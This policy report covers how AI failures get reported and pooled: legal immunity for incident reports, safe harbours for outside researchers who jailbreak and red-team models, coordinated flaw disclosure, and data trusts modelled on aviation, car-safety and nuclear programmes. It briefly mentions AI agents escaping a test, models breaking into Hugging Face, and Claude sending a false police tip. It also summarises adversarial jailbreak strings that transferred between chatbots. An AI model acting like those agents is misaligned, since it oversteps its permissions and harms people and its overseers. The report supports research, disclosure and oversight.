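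The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack. A company that follows the act's rules can't be sued for sharing this information, and doesn't lose any legal privilege or trade secret protection by giving it to the government. Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law, and regulators generally can't use it to take action against the company's lawful activities. The company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

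The Act removes legal obstacles but gives companies little reason to share. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, largely because a major federal contributor stopped sharing. Company lawyers will also be reluctant to rely on legal protection that may lapse before the next incident. The Act expired in October 2025, Congress revived it that November with a temporary extension, and a year later it was again close to expiring.

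An AI law would need to give immunity to both companies and their employees, because the two kinds produce different reports. Company immunity encourages an official account with logs and analysis attached. Employee immunity matters most when managers don't want to file a report. The law should also state that a company can't silence an employee, or block the use of the employee's evidence, by filing its own protected report about the same event.

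### Whether immunity lets negligent companies escape

Immunity that covers conduct has a serious problem, because a careless company could report its failures and avoid the consequences. Suppose a violation carries a $10 million fine and a regulator has a 20% chance of discovering it, so the expected fine is $2 million. If reporting cancels the fine, a company saves $2 million by reporting, but it also loses a $2 million incentive to prevent the violation.

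Immunity that covers only the report avoids most of this. The regulator can't use the report but still has a 20% chance of finding the violation by other means, so the expected fine remains $2 million. Reporting no longer hurts the company, but it doesn't help it either, which is why aviation adds a limited waiver for honest mistakes.

A separate FAA programme that lets companies avoid fines by disclosing their own violations has tested the objection in practice. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used it to disclose that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks. The immunity had conditions, including that the airline stop the violation at once, but the FAA supervisor who was supposed to enforce them accepted the disclosure and let Southwest keep flying the aircraft for several days before inspecting them. Inspections later found cracks in six. The abuse became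 a scandal only after two FAA inspectors, under whistleblower protection, took their complaints to Congress. Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

A weakness of report-only immunity is that once a regulator has read a protected report, the company can claim that all the regulator's later evidence came from it. In 1990, an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because testimony he had given to Congress under use immunity might have influenced witnesses. ASRS reduces this risk by keeping the reports at NASA. For AI in the US, the closest equivalent may be the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has technical staff and doesn't regulate AI companies. But it is part of a government that buys their products and wants to influence them, so companies might trust it less than pilots trust NASA.

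GovAI has proposed piloting safe harbours for early and candid reports, and some of the terms could come from the aviation rules. A protected report should be inadmissible against the company that filed it, but the records behind it should stay available to regulators and victims. Regulators should waive fines only for inadvertent violations that injured nobody, and a company should lose the waiver if it repeats a violation or fails to fix it. State regulators could waive their own fines, but only legislation could keep the reports out of private lawsuits.

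The ten-day rule is also worth copying because its deadline can start when the reporter *should have* known about the violation. Most AI reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, which rewards companies for not looking. Under aviation's wording, a developer could lose its immunity if its logs recorded a model's intrusion and it left them unread for six months.

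## Legal protection for outside researchers who find flaws

Outside researchers can test a released AI system themselves and publish what goes wrong, without waiting for the company to share its records. They also know how many tests they ran, so their results include the exposure data that most public records of AI failures lack. But they may risk being sued or losing their accounts.

AI companies' terms of service usually forbid users from making a model produce harmful material or bypassing its safeguards. This is sensible for ordinary users, but researchers can't find out whether a model will help write malware without asking it to. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel write that some terms may also prohibit "automatic data collection". A broad reading of that phrase could cover a script that sends a model a few thousand test questions.

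Companies do enforce these rules against researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did this most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation after he investigated whether its image generator produced images that plagiarised existing work. Replacing accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

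Many researchers use the same account for all their work, so a ban can stop projects unrelated to the test that triggered it. Some therefore choose milder topics, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Longpre et al. gathered these reports from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues. They acknowledge that this method misses anyone who was too worried to start, so nobody knows how much research the rules have prevented.

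Two US laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses technology that protects copyrighted work. It isn't clear how either law applies to someone who "jailbreaks" a chatbot by writing prompts that get it to break its safety rules. In its defence against The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its models amounted to hacking.

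Losing an account is probably the more realistic danger, since the cases Longpre and colleagues describe in AI safety research are suspensions. When the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI research from Section 1201 in 2024, it similarly thought that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own services.

### From threats to bounties in software security

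Software companies once treated outside testers much the same way. In 2001, the recording industry warned the computer scientist Edward Felten that he could face legal action under the copyright act if he published a paper on breaking its music watermarks, although it had invited the public to try. He withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another a few months later. In 2008, Boston's transit authority sued three students who had found flaws in its fare cards, and a judge temporarily barred them from giving a talk.

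Companies gradually found it more useful to receive such reports than to fight them. Many now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and how to report a flaw, and often includes a promise not to sue. Some also run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. Netscape ran an early one in 1995, and Google started paying for reports in 2010.

Deadlines dealt with the remaining dispute, over when a researcher may publish. Attackers could exploit a flaw published immediately, but a company could delay a repair indefinitely if the researcher promised to wait for it. In 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, set a deadline of 90 days. After that, it would normally publish whether or not the company had fixed the flaw.

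The US Justice Department followed in 2022 with a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the computer-fraud law. Researchers have to design their tests to avoid harm and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy restrains federal prosecutors, but companies can still sue. It also may not cover much AI research, as Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For instance, a prompt that makes a chatbot encourage self-harm exposes a serious fault that may not count as a security flaw.

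There is decent evidence that disclosure changed companies' behaviour. Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that a software company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. In 2021, companies took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw that Project Zero reported to them, down from about 80 in 2018. Bounties also bring in reports. The US Defense Department's first bounty, in 2016, produced 138 valid reports in under a month, and OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 reports between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

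This evidence is about publicity, deadlines and money. It doesn't isolate the effect of promising not to sue researchers, or of the Justice Department's policy. Researchers presumably report more flaws when they feel safe from legal action, but how many more is unknown.

### Protection from lawsuits and from bans

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024. None offered comprehensive protection for outside research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by six of the same researchers, reported no improvement on that point. Some companies had promised not to sue over traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise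 to some research on model safety after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper.

The paper proposes two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules, and to waive the terms of service that would forbid their tests. It can't protect them from criminal prosecution. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for this research, and to restore any account suspended by mistake. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still interrupt a study by suspending the researcher's account.

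The technical promise is harder to keep, because an account used for research can look just like one used for crime. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys, and answer for any misuse. Meta has shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. The alternative is an open appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers, for researchers who have already lost an account. Approval in advance prevents more interruptions, but a company could choose to work only with friendly institutions.

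### What developers had adopted by late 2026

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting these ideas in March 2024, but adoption has been slow. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Of the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws, 67% included some form of legal safe harbour, compared with 18% of the 120 whose policies did not. Overall, roughly one in five of the 264 companies offered safe harbour.

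Even those promises may not cover safety research. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them, while nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model, accepted reports of it. Companies gave some reasonable explanations for excluding jailbreaks, such as that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session or can't be fully fixed. But they could also care more about protecting their property than about learning what their models will output.

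In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard legal promise for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne says new customers get its older promise, for security research, by default but must opt in to the AI version. It named no adopters in the launch announcement. Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, but Anthropic's May 2026 policy is narrower than both the 2024 proposal and HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

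| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anthropic's bug bounty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone, according to HackerOne's guidance | Anthropic |
| Waiver of terms that forbid testing | Yes | Yes, within limits | None stated |
| Protection from account bans | Yes, with an appeal | None stated | None stated |
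| Jailbreaks | Covered | Covered | Out of scope, though Anthropic invites reports by email |

Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw in its systems until it gives written permission, and its policy sets no deadline of its own for giving it. The policy does allow researchers to report similar flaws to other companies.

OpenAI now pays for reports of more kinds of flaws. TechTarget reported that OpenAI excluded model-safety problems from its first bounty in 2023 because they weren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, including attacks that hijack a user's AI agent and agents that take harmful actions on their own. These are useful kinds of failure data, but the announcement doesn't mention lawsuits or account bans, and general jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI accepts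 some jailbreaks in private campaigns. For one on biological dangers, it selects the participants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Several developers have adopted part of a legal safe harbour, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have promised to protect researchers' accounts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks of probing a model.

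Governments could require more protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported a safe harbour, arguing that thousands of outsiders can examine models on a larger scale and more independently than company staff and contractors can. California passed SB 53 a few months later without one. Governments could also favour products open to outside testing when they buy AI. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute highlights this recommendation from a 2025 paper on flaw reporting.

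### Whether protection would shelter attackers

Companies worry that someone who wants a model's help with a crime could claim to be doing research. The 2024 proposal answers this with rules of engagement, taken largely from software security. Researchers must:

- test only the systems that the policy covers
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
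- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming users
- stop as soon as they come across other people's data, report it and delete their copies
- obey the law.

Under HackerOne's version, demanding payment for findings or copying a model to build a competing product may also be a sign of bad faith. If a dispute arose, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would make researchers show that they had met the conditions.

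This answer is convincing for lawsuits. A criminal who never reports the flaw has broken the rules, so the company can still sue. Nobody has to decide in advance who is honest, because a court can look at what the person did.

It works less well for account bans, which companies often have to decide on quickly. Suppose 10,000 accounts set off a misuse alarm in a month and 50 of them belong to real researchers. If all 50 say so, and 5% of the other users falsely claim to be researchers, only about one claim in eleven will be true. A company that restored every account on request would mostly be helping people who lied. This is a good reason to have universities vet researchers beforehand, at least for dangerous subjects, but it doesn't justify refusing all protection.

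Some results are dangerous even when the researcher is honest, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. OpenAI has reason to restrict who looks for these. But a permanent ban on discussing the results would go too far, because a researcher could publish how often the safeguards failed without publishing the prompt.

### One flaw, many developers

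A flaw found in one company's model often exists in others. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues discovered strings of apparently meaningless characters that could make chatbots comply with harmful requests. They developed the strings on open models, whose internals they could inspect, but the strings also worked on commercial ones. Google's PaLM 2 complied with 66% of the test requests and Anthropic's Claude 2 with about 2%.

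*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by 34 authors, proposes a system for flaws like this. Longpre and Appel describe it as starting with a standard report, in which the researcher lists the models affected, when the tests were run, what the flaw is, how to reproduce it and which company policies it violates. The report should also state how often the flaw appears, which can take many tests to estimate. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, while 60 in 100 narrow the range to between 50% and 70%. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts hijacking attacks only if they work at least half the time, so a report based on ten attempts could easily be wrong about whether an attack qualifies.

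Each developer would run a disclosure programme that accepts safety problems as well as security ones, takes anonymous reports and protects people who follow its rules. The researcher wouldn't have to contact each developer, because a new coordination centre would send the report on Zou's strings to Google, Anthropic and the other affected developers, as well as to the platforms that host open models and the companies that build apps on them. The centre would set a date for making the flaw public and consider requests for more time. Copies of open models that people had already downloaded would still be vulnerable after that date.

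At present, the researcher has to do most of the work of reporting a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three allowed anonymous reports. It found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors. Anthropic used to ask researchers to send a separate report to every affected company (Anthropic, 2026).

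*FLARE-AI* presents a tool of the same name, built to make reporting flaws easier. The researcher indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it, and the tool then shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. It produces a file that other organisations' software can read and, if the researcher agrees, sends it to the developers and databases concerned. It directs reports of child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities.

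The tool only delivers reports, whereas the proposed centre would also negotiate deadlines and make recipients respond. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have tried the tool with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending reports widely also makes leaks more likely. If 20 organisations receive details of an unfixed flaw and each has a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. A centre should therefore send dangerous details only to those who can fix the problem, and a summary to the rest.

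### What outsiders still can't see

Even complete protection would cover only what an outsider can reach, normally a released model. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so nobody outside OpenAI could have tested it. A safe harbour wouldn't have helped anyone find Claude's false police tip either, because it was in Anthropic's logs. Outsiders also can't see the training runs where OpenAI later found early signs of the behaviour behind the breach.

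Outside researchers may find that a jailbreak works on 40% of test prompts, but only the company's logs could show how often real users try it. Researchers also often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that blocked the request. And the company may change the model before anyone can repeat the test.

Researchers can get more access by agreement with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests including a safe harbour in the contract to protect evaluators who use the agreed methods and stay within the agreed scope. It also warns that a company's right to review findings can delay them or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. It recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control, which METR didn't have in its investigation at OpenAI.

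*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes broad academic agreement that deeper access allows better scrutiny, and that secure facilities can provide this access with limited risk to companies' secrets. It also notes that existing facilities fall short of what is possible. Until companies or governments close that gap, developers will keep deciding which outsiders see their internal records.

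## Data trusts and other ways of pooling failure records

Companies that won't open their failure records to outsiders may still agree to pool them. In a data trust, an independent steward holds the pooled data and controls its use under rules agreed with the contributors. It usually works like this:

1. Each company signs an agreement with the steward and sends it records, or lets it search records on the company's own servers.
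2. The steward removes names, converts the records to a common format and matches them with other data, such as weather or police reports.
3. A board that includes the contributors decides which questions the steward may ask.
4. The steward runs the analysis and releases only combined results, often just to the contributors.

A trust can hold records of ordinary operation as well as failures, so the steward can calculate failure rates. A trust's rules mostly restrict how people may use the data. CANSO's *Safety Data Governance* (2024), a model policy from an association of air traffic control providers, prohibits using pooled data for oversight, competition, punishment or litigation.

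### Airlines pool their flight data

The best-known example is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the airlines started in October 2007. Seven airlines joined at the start, according to ASIAS. Its members now include 45 commercial airlines, which operate nearly all US airline flights, as well as private operators, manufacturers and trade associations. The FAA funds it, and MITRE, the nonprofit that started the CVE list of software flaws, is its steward.

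Airlines contribute flight-recorder data from ordinary flights and voluntary safety reports from their crews. MITRE combines these with radar tracks, weather records and other data. An executive board from government and industry must authorise each analysis. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an agreement with accident investigators bars everyone involved from using the confidential data to judge an individual contributor's safety. In return for their data, airlines receive the results and can compare themselves with the average.

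The first study found a problem that no airline would have found alone. Pilots had complained about frequent "Terrain, Terrain" warnings on approach to airports near mountains. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) reports that, according to the pooled data, some of the minimum altitudes controllers could assign were badly designed for the ground below. An airline could see its own false alarms, but only the FAA could correct the altitudes. Analysts first identified the pattern near Oakland, California, and the FAA then searched for it at other airports. An FAA official predicted that new altitudes, approach routes and warning software would eliminate more than 98% of the unnecessary alerts. Some crews had stopped responding to the alerts, according to a Southwest Airlines manager, so reducing them would matter.

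Anonymity made other studies harder. When analysts examined mid-air collision warnings, the pilots' reports lacked exact locations. The flight recordings could have supplied them, but MITRE couldn't tell which report and recording came from the same flight. Members didn't agree to match data flight by flight until 2015. According to ASIAS, a 2021 study of irregular signals from runway guidance equipment would have been impossible without that change. An AI trust should let its steward match records from the start, even if nobody else can.

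ASIAS has kept its contributors' trust. *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (Business Aviation Insider, 2017) reports that by 2017 ASIAS had had no known security breach, its data had led to no enforcement case, and no airline had left over privacy. Its effect on safety is harder to measure. Its more than 150 studies have led the industry to adopt 24 sets of safety measures. But McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* notes that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight had already fallen by 83% in the decade before ASIAS existed. Later improvements may therefore also have other causes.

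The 2025 collision near Washington exposed the system's limits. ASIAS had access to radar data on how close aircraft came to one another, but the NTSB found that it wasn't actively monitoring those data. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see them. The Army, which operated the helicopter, did not take part. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

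Even the accident investigators received only high-level summaries of the pilots' and controllers' confidential reports. They also faced conflicting counts of close encounters, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter and publish a database of them. A trust that only answers approved questions can miss a danger nobody has asked about. An AI trust should therefore also run regular searches for known warning signs, and its steward should have a duty to warn anyone at risk, including non-members.

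### Carmakers pool crash and equipment data

MITRE also runs the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, voluntarily share data. It began as a pilot project in 2018. The eight carmakers on an early list, which included General Motors, Toyota and Honda but not Tesla, held 70% of the US market in 2019, according to ExecutiveBiz. MITRE (2025) promises members that it will keep the data secure and aggregated, and that nobody will use the data for competitive advantage.

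A carmaker knows which of its cars have automatic emergency braking but doesn't hear about most crashes. Police crash reports often don't list the car's equipment. PARTS combines the two sources to compare cars with and without a system.

Researchers can make this kind of comparison without mileage data. They count how often cars hit the vehicle in front and divide by the number of crashes that the system can't prevent, such as being hit from behind. Suppose cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so only 51 times. The system has then cut those crashes by 49%. MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024) reports that PARTS found this reduction in its 2022 study.

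| Equipment | Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49% |
| Collision warning alone | Hitting the vehicle in front | 16% |
| Lane-departure warning and lane-keeping | Single car leaving the road | 8% |

A second study, published in January 2025, covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. In newer models, automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by up to 52%, according to PARTS's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*.

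PARTS was willing to publish the 8% figure for lane-keeping, which no carmaker would want to advertise. But the published results combine all the companies, so a buyer can't find out whose brakes work best. An average of 49% could mean that every company's system prevents about half of these crashes, or that some prevent 70% and others 28%. Outside researchers can't check because they don't have the underlying data. The studies are also limited to cars with human drivers, and NHTSA describes automated driving as something PARTS may study "one day".

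### How nuclear operators made sharing stick

US nuclear operators went further after failing to learn from a near miss. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. A misleading gauge reading led the plant's operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in about 20 minutes.

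Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wrote internal memos urging the company to warn its other customers. The company still hadn't effectively warned them by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at another of its reactors, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor had been running at nearly full power. Operators made the same mistake and didn't stop the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

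That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. Plants report their failures to INPO, whose analysts look for problems that could happen elsewhere and recommend precautions. Every two years or so, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants inspects each plant, checks whether it has acted on the recommendations and gives it a score.

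Peer pressure makes companies take the scores seriously. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which chief executives saw how every company had scored. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the scores when it sets premiums. Federal law requires the owners of all large reactors to help pay for a severe accident at any one of them, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, so each company has a direct financial interest in its competitors' safety.

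INPO also needed a regulator behind it. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply across the industry in the 1980s, but the decline can't all be credited to INPO, because the regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

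This candour depends on keeping the public out, so people who live near a nuclear plant can't look up its INPO score. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how well INPO works. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the damage in time, and outsiders couldn't read what INPO had told the owner.

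Nuclear plants must report many events to the regulator, which publishes those reports and its own inspection findings. The confidential system run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) therefore adds to a public record. An AI version of INPO would start with most of the same secrecy but no comparable public record. It would also have little of INPO's leverage, because AI developers don't share the consequences of a competitor's accident or need a licence to operate.

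### What the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers

AI developers' closest equivalent is the agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's six members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The announcement, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sets out three categories of information. It doesn't list incidents or near misses separately, so whether one is covered depends on what it reveals. The last column of this table applies the categories to agents that escape a test, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

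| Category | Examples | Would it cover an escaped agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Possibly, if the escape exposed a flaw in the model or its safeguards |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Probably not, because this covers attacks on models, not by them |
| Capabilities of concern | Hacking, help with biological weapons, model autonomy | Yes, if the capability could cause large-scale harm |

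The false murder tip that Claude sent to the police would probably not fit any category, and neither would most robot accidents. This is a problem for the Forum's argument that near misses belong in voluntary channels like its own.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, members may use what they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and doing safety research. This should make companies less afraid that rivals will use their records to build better products.

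In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It added that the Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that have both legitimate and dangerous uses.

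The Forum's updates are hard to check because they don't give the number of records shared or identify a safeguard that changed as a result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that "details on implementation and use are unclear". Its assessment cited only the 2025 announcement, but the later updates don't provide those details either. By contrast, less than two years after ASIAS began, its members could describe a specific hazard, where they had first found it and what the FAA was doing about it. The Forum has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but it could publish a count of them without helping an attacker.

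Academics remain outside the agreement. The Forum calls its current membership a first step and argues that these companies are the ones building the technical solutions. It plans to include other frontier developers next and is exploring exchanges with governments. It also hopes to share some tools more widely but has announced no plan to give academics the underlying records.

ASIAS lists 15 universities among its members, but some of them train pilots and have flight data to contribute. Most university AI researchers have no comparable records, so a trust that admits only contributors would exclude them unless it counted their analysis as a contribution.

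### Five robot groups with 40 failures each

Robotics groups already pool demonstrations, but mostly successful ones. Suppose five groups have robots that hand objects to people, and each has recorded 40 cases in which the robot let go too early. They want to know whether a brief dip in grip force gives enough warning to prevent a drop.

The groups first agree on what counts as a drop. Each group then sends the steward its 40 failures, 40 randomly chosen successful handovers and the total number of attempts. The steward aligns the timing of the recordings and checks the labels.

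Suppose the dip comes before 60% of drops but also occurs in 40% of successful handovers. A group working alone would have about a 44% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With a pool of 200 failures and 200 successes, the chance rises to about 98%. Pooling also helps with rarer causes. If a worn gripper pad causes 5% of drops, one group would have about two examples and the pool about ten.

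The groups can also test whether a failure detector works on a robot it wasn't trained on, which no group could do with only its own robot. The steward trains the detector on four groups' recordings, tests it on the fifth group's, and repeats this until each group's recordings have been used for testing.

The pool is less informative than 200 unrelated failures would be, because drops from the same laboratory tend to be alike. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as

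*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *N* is the total number of cases, *m* is the number from each group and ρ measures how alike cases from the same group are. A ρ of 0 means that they are no more alike than cases from different groups, and 1 means that they are identical. If ρ is 0.05, the 200 drops are worth about 68 independent ones for estimating how common the dip is across robots in general. One group's 40 are worth about 14. A sixth group would therefore add more than another 40 drops from the first.

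The attempt totals are also needed to compare groups. If one group had 40 drops in 4,000 handovers and another had 40 in 40,000, the first group's robot drops objects ten times as often. A combined rate would hide this difference, so the steward should privately tell each group how it compares with the rest, as ASIAS does with airlines.

### What an AI or robotics trust would need

A common record format is hard to agree on. ASIAS and 22 airlines had to define an unstable landing approach exactly, using criteria such as descending faster than 1,500 feet per minute for at least three seconds. Southwest still found the comparisons difficult because airlines had different aircraft and data of varying quality. An AI trust would need similarly exact rules, such as counting an escape attempt whenever an agent sends a request to a blocked address. It could start with two or three types of failure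 and add more once the definitions work.

The trust should also set a minimum contribution. Preferably, the steward would choose a random sample of each company's test runs or robot attempts, including the successes. If the trust asked only for a certain number of failures, companies could send their most harmless ones. Companies would also have to submit every serious failure, since a random sample would miss most of the rare ones.

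Vetted researchers could work with the records without taking copies. The US Census Bureau already lets approved researchers analyse confidential data on businesses and households in a secure environment, and its staff check the results before release. For AI records, the steward could be a government laboratory or a university, an option Kelley describes for crash data.

The steward would have to check for results that reveal one company's figures. If only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own number to learn the other's. Even with six contributors, anyone who has the total for all six and the total for five of them can subtract to find the sixth company's number. The trust could require at least four contributors to any published figure and refuse overlapping requests. With so few frontier developers, though, these rules would block some useful questions.

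A board made up only of contributors also has a reason to reject questions that could embarrass them. Independent members should therefore hold a majority, and the board should publish the questions it rejects, with its reasons.

Competition law is a concern when rivals work together. In 1969, US carmakers settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of using a joint agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. An AI trust could reduce the risk by excluding prices, customer lists and release dates, and by letting only the steward see each company's raw records. Its members could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. If the trust qualified as a research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, registering it would generally limit private antitrust claims to actual damages instead of triple damages.

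Free riders are easier to deal with in a trust than in an informal exchange, because the steward can refuse to give them anything. ASIAS charges no fee but requires members to share data. Suppose a company loses 3 points by sharing its records and gains 5 from each other company's records. In a six-company trust, a contributor gains 25 points and loses 3, a net gain of 22. A company that could take the records without contributing would gain the full 25, but it gains nothing if the trust excludes it.

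The trust should publish its findings, even though non-members will then get some of the benefits. It could give members more detailed results a few months earlier, but it should send urgent warnings to everyone at once. Early access may not persuade a company with far more data than its rivals to join. A government could then do as the nuclear insurers did and make membership a condition of something the company wants, such as federal contracts.
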